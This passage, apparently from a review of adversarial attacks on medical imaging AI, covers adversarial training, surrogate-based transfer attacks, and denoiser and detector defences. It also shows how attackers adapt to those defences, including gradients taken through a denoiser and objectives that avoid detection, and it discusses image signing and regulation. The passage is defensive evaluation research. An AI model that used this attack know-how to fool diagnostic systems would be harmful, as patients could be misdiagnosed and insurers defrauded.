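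A linear model shows why this can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means disease. Suppose also that, after centring, one pixel averages $m$ in diseased images and $-m$ in healthy ones. A weight $w$ with the right sign moves the total in the correct direction by $|w|m$ on average, but an attacker can move it back by $|w|\epsilon$. The net benefit is

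$$|w|\,(m - \epsilon)$$

If $m$ is 0.01 and the budget is 0.02, the benefit is negative, and adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero, even though thousands of such pixels together might have identified the disease reliably on clean images. Deep networks are more complicated, but a similar tradeoff arises whenever a useful sign is fainter than the perturbation budget, as some early signs of disease may be.

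In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, defended models averaged 87.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.7% on ImageNet, compared with 94.0% and 75.8% for undefended models. The two groups also differ in architecture, so these gaps are only a rough estimate of how much the defenses reduce accuracy. Based on the ImageNet figures from the game, a defended model would make fewer errors overall only if an attacker altered at least 16% of the images. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. A manufacturer might accept more ordinary errors to prevent fraud, but it should do so knowingly.

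Adversarial training can also appear to work when it doesn't. If the inner search uses a single FGSM step, the model may learn to give misleading gradients without becoming much harder to fool. White-box FGSM then fails, but an example made on another model still works. To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training in 2017, which adds examples computed on other, fixed models. If $\theta_k$ are the weights of fixed model $f_k$, this part of the training solves

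$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,k}\left[L\big(f(x+\delta_k;\theta),\, y\big)\right], \qquad \delta_k \approx \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_k(x+\delta;\theta_k),\, y\big)$$

The model being trained can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients, because other models generate them. Training on them simulates transfer attacks, but the protection may not extend to attacks that use surrogates unlike those in the ensemble. Bortsova and colleagues cite the same work as finding that adversarial training is much less successful against black-box attacks than against white-box ones.

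There is little medical evidence on how well adversarial training stops transfer attacks. The 2025 work on hierarchical training for tissue images did not isolate transfer between matched models. Bortsova and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which adversarial pre-training on ImageNet substantially improved white-box robustness on CIFAR images. That study also used adversarial training during fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a hospital would keep the benefit after ordinary fine-tuning.

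A useful medical experiment would be to train one target model normally and another adversarially on the same scans, attack both using normally and adversarially trained surrogates, and report each target's AUC on clean scans.

### Do defended models make better surrogates?

Awad and colleagues found that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones. Fenaux and colleagues compared defended surrogates with one another and found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. These findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different comparisons.

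For that comparison, Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness, randomly chose one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking, and used these surrogates to attack the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a moderate true correlation could easily give a result in that range, so the experiment doesn't rule out a link.

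Both studies did compare defended and ordinary surrogates, and here they agree on one kind of target and disagree on the other:

| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Surrogates | Four architectures, each trained both ways | 12 ordinary and 6 defended, with differing architectures |
| Attacks | One | Nine |
| Test budget | 16/255 | 8/255 and 4/255 |
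| Better surrogate against defended targets | Defended | Defended |
| Better surrogate against ordinary targets | Defended | Ordinary, by a wide margin |

In tests by Awad and colleagues, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates cut the accuracy of defended targets to 13.2%, while attacks from ordinary surrogates cut it only to 48.1%. For ordinary targets, the figures were 26.6% and 32.9%. The tests included an adversarially trained and an ordinary version of each architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference between them.

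The test budget is harder to defend. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of 2/255 but tested them with changes of up to 16/255. White-box PGD at 5/255 had already cut the accuracy of one robust target, NASNetLarge, from 63.5% to 12.8%. The robust targets' low accuracy at 16/255 therefore shows how they perform well outside the range their training covered. Even before the attack, these targets made more errors than ordinary models usually do, and the averages don't correct for this.

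The difference in budgets might explain the disagreement about ordinary targets. Training against a small budget could produce a smoother surrogate that still uses many of the same features as ordinary models. Training against a larger one could make the surrogate stop using those features, so attacks on it would not alter them. Alternatively, changes to whole-object features may need a large budget to work. Running both groups of surrogates at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would help separate these explanations.

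One attack, LGV, did transfer well from defended to ordinary models in the CIFAR-10 tests. It continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it. With the middle-ranked defended surrogate, it raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 85.9 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes the defence, so the surrogate is no longer robust.

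Neither study used medical images, but both suggest that testing only with ordinary surrogates can miss stronger attacks on defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.6 percentage points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. A manufacturer that adversarially trains its model should include an adversarially trained surrogate in the test, or it may greatly overstate the protection. Awad and colleagues also want developers to measure how useful a robust model is for attacking other models. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights.

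### Cleaning and detecting altered images

A manufacturer that can't retrain its model can try to remove the perturbation from an image before the model receives it. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* (Kansal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) tested this on chest X-rays classed as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. It transferred FGSM and PGD attacks from a VGG-19 surrogate to COVID-Net, which has a different architecture. The attacks reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 91% to 8% and COVID-Net's from 87% to 64% or 67%.

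Their defence is a denoiser, a network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. One version learned to make each cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. It had no effect on accuracy, probably because the perturbations were too small to influence that training much. Another version learned to reduce

$$\left\| f_l(x) - f_l\big(D(x')\big) \right\|$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the altered one, $D$ the denoiser and $f_l$ the classifier's output at layer $l$. This training rewards the denoiser for restoring the classifier's response, even if the image looks different. Kansal and colleagues used the class scores at the end of the VGG-19 surrogate.

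On altered images, this version raised the surrogate's accuracy from 8% to 82% but lowered COVID-Net's from 64% to 33%. COVID-Net's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0 for COVID-19 and pneumonia and 0.50 for normal. A model that called every X-ray normal would get the same figures if the three classes were equally common, so the defence apparently caused COVID-Net to miss every patient with either disease.

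The paper calls the successful case "white box" and the failure "black box" based on whether the denoiser was trained with the classifier it protects, not on what the attacker knows. A manufacturer could avoid the failure by training the denoiser with its own model. It would also need to test the two together on clean images, since Kansal and colleagues report results with the denoiser only for altered images.

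More importantly, the attacker in this test ignored the denoiser. An attacker who knows about it can treat the denoiser and classifier as one network. With $z = D(x)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x)),\, y\big) = J_D(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z),\, y\big)$$

where $J_D(x)$ describes how the denoiser's output responds to each input pixel. PGD with this gradient searches for changes that survive cleaning. An outsider without the denoiser's weights could train a similar one, attack it together with a surrogate classifier, and hope that the result transfers. The 82% therefore measures protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't adapt to it.

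Detectors have the same weakness. A detector gives each image a suspicion score $s(x')$ and rejects the image if the score is too high. The attacker can respond by maximising

$$L\big(f(x'),\, y\big) - \lambda\, s(x')$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Bortsova and colleagues note that adversarial examples can raise a model's uncertainty or produce inconsistent explanations of its answer, but that attackers can easily get around detectors based on either sign if they plan for them. The lesion attack of Li and colleagues is a medical example of such planning, since it avoids the background changes that detectors can pick up.

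False alarms are another problem. Suppose an attacker alters 10 of 100,000 images, and a detector catches 90% of altered images but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would catch nine attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. A detector makes more sense where attacks are more likely, or where a flag leads to something minor, such as asking a person to read the image.

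A fair test of either defence should include examples made without it, examples made through a surrogate copy of it, and a white-box attack through the real defence and model. If the defence stops only the first kind, it has mainly made attacks more complicated to carry out.

### Securing the path from scanner to model

Protecting the image file can stop an attack before it reaches the model. The scanner can compute a short code from the pixel values and sign it with a secret key, and software in front of the model can check the signature before accepting the image. The check fails if even one pixel value has changed by one step, however well the attack would have transferred.

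Signatures are hard to use in practice because images pass through many systems. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) lists acquisition, archives, workstations and reporting software among the places where data are at risk during transfer. DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, predates concern about cybersecurity and has serious gaps, according to work that Bortsova and colleagues cite. Legitimate cropping or compression also changes pixels, so each system that does this has to check the old signature and issue a new one. If an attacker controls any of those systems, the final signature is little evidence that the image is authentic.

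Signing also fails against someone who controls the image from the start, such as the dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' fraud scenario, who takes and uploads the photograph. An insurer could require an app that signs each photograph as the camera takes it, and have an independent clinic rephotograph a random sample of patients. These measures are more expensive than a software defence, but knowing the model doesn't help the dermatologist get past them.

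### Guidelines, regulators and documented attacks

Professional guidance concentrates on ordinary cyberattacks. In 2025, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published a joint white paper, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it covers protection of the imaging pipeline, staff training, and recovery from data breaches and ransomware. Radiology Business' summary, *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity*, includes "monitoring for adversarial threats" in its advice on AI and cloud storage but doesn't define the phrase, which could mean intruders in general.

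The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to guard against adversarial examples where appropriate. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration listed inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to AI-enabled devices. Neither text specifies a perturbation budget or a set of surrogate models, so manufacturers have to design and justify their own tests.

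No one seems to have publicly documented the use of an adversarial example against a medical imaging system in clinical use. Hospitals do report other kinds of attack, and Healthcare in Europe cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025. Po-Hao Chen, the white paper's lead author, said there were no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically, so even ordinary attacks on them are poorly counted. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports that Renato Cuocolo, speaking at a European radiology congress in 2026, described a future threat in which an extortionist secretly corrupts a few images and sells the list of genuine ones.

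The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because a successful adversarial example looks like an ordinary model error. Hospitals could make attacks easier to find by keeping a protected copy of each image as it leaves the scanner. When a model's answer looks wrong, an investigator could compare that copy with the image the model received and run the model on both.
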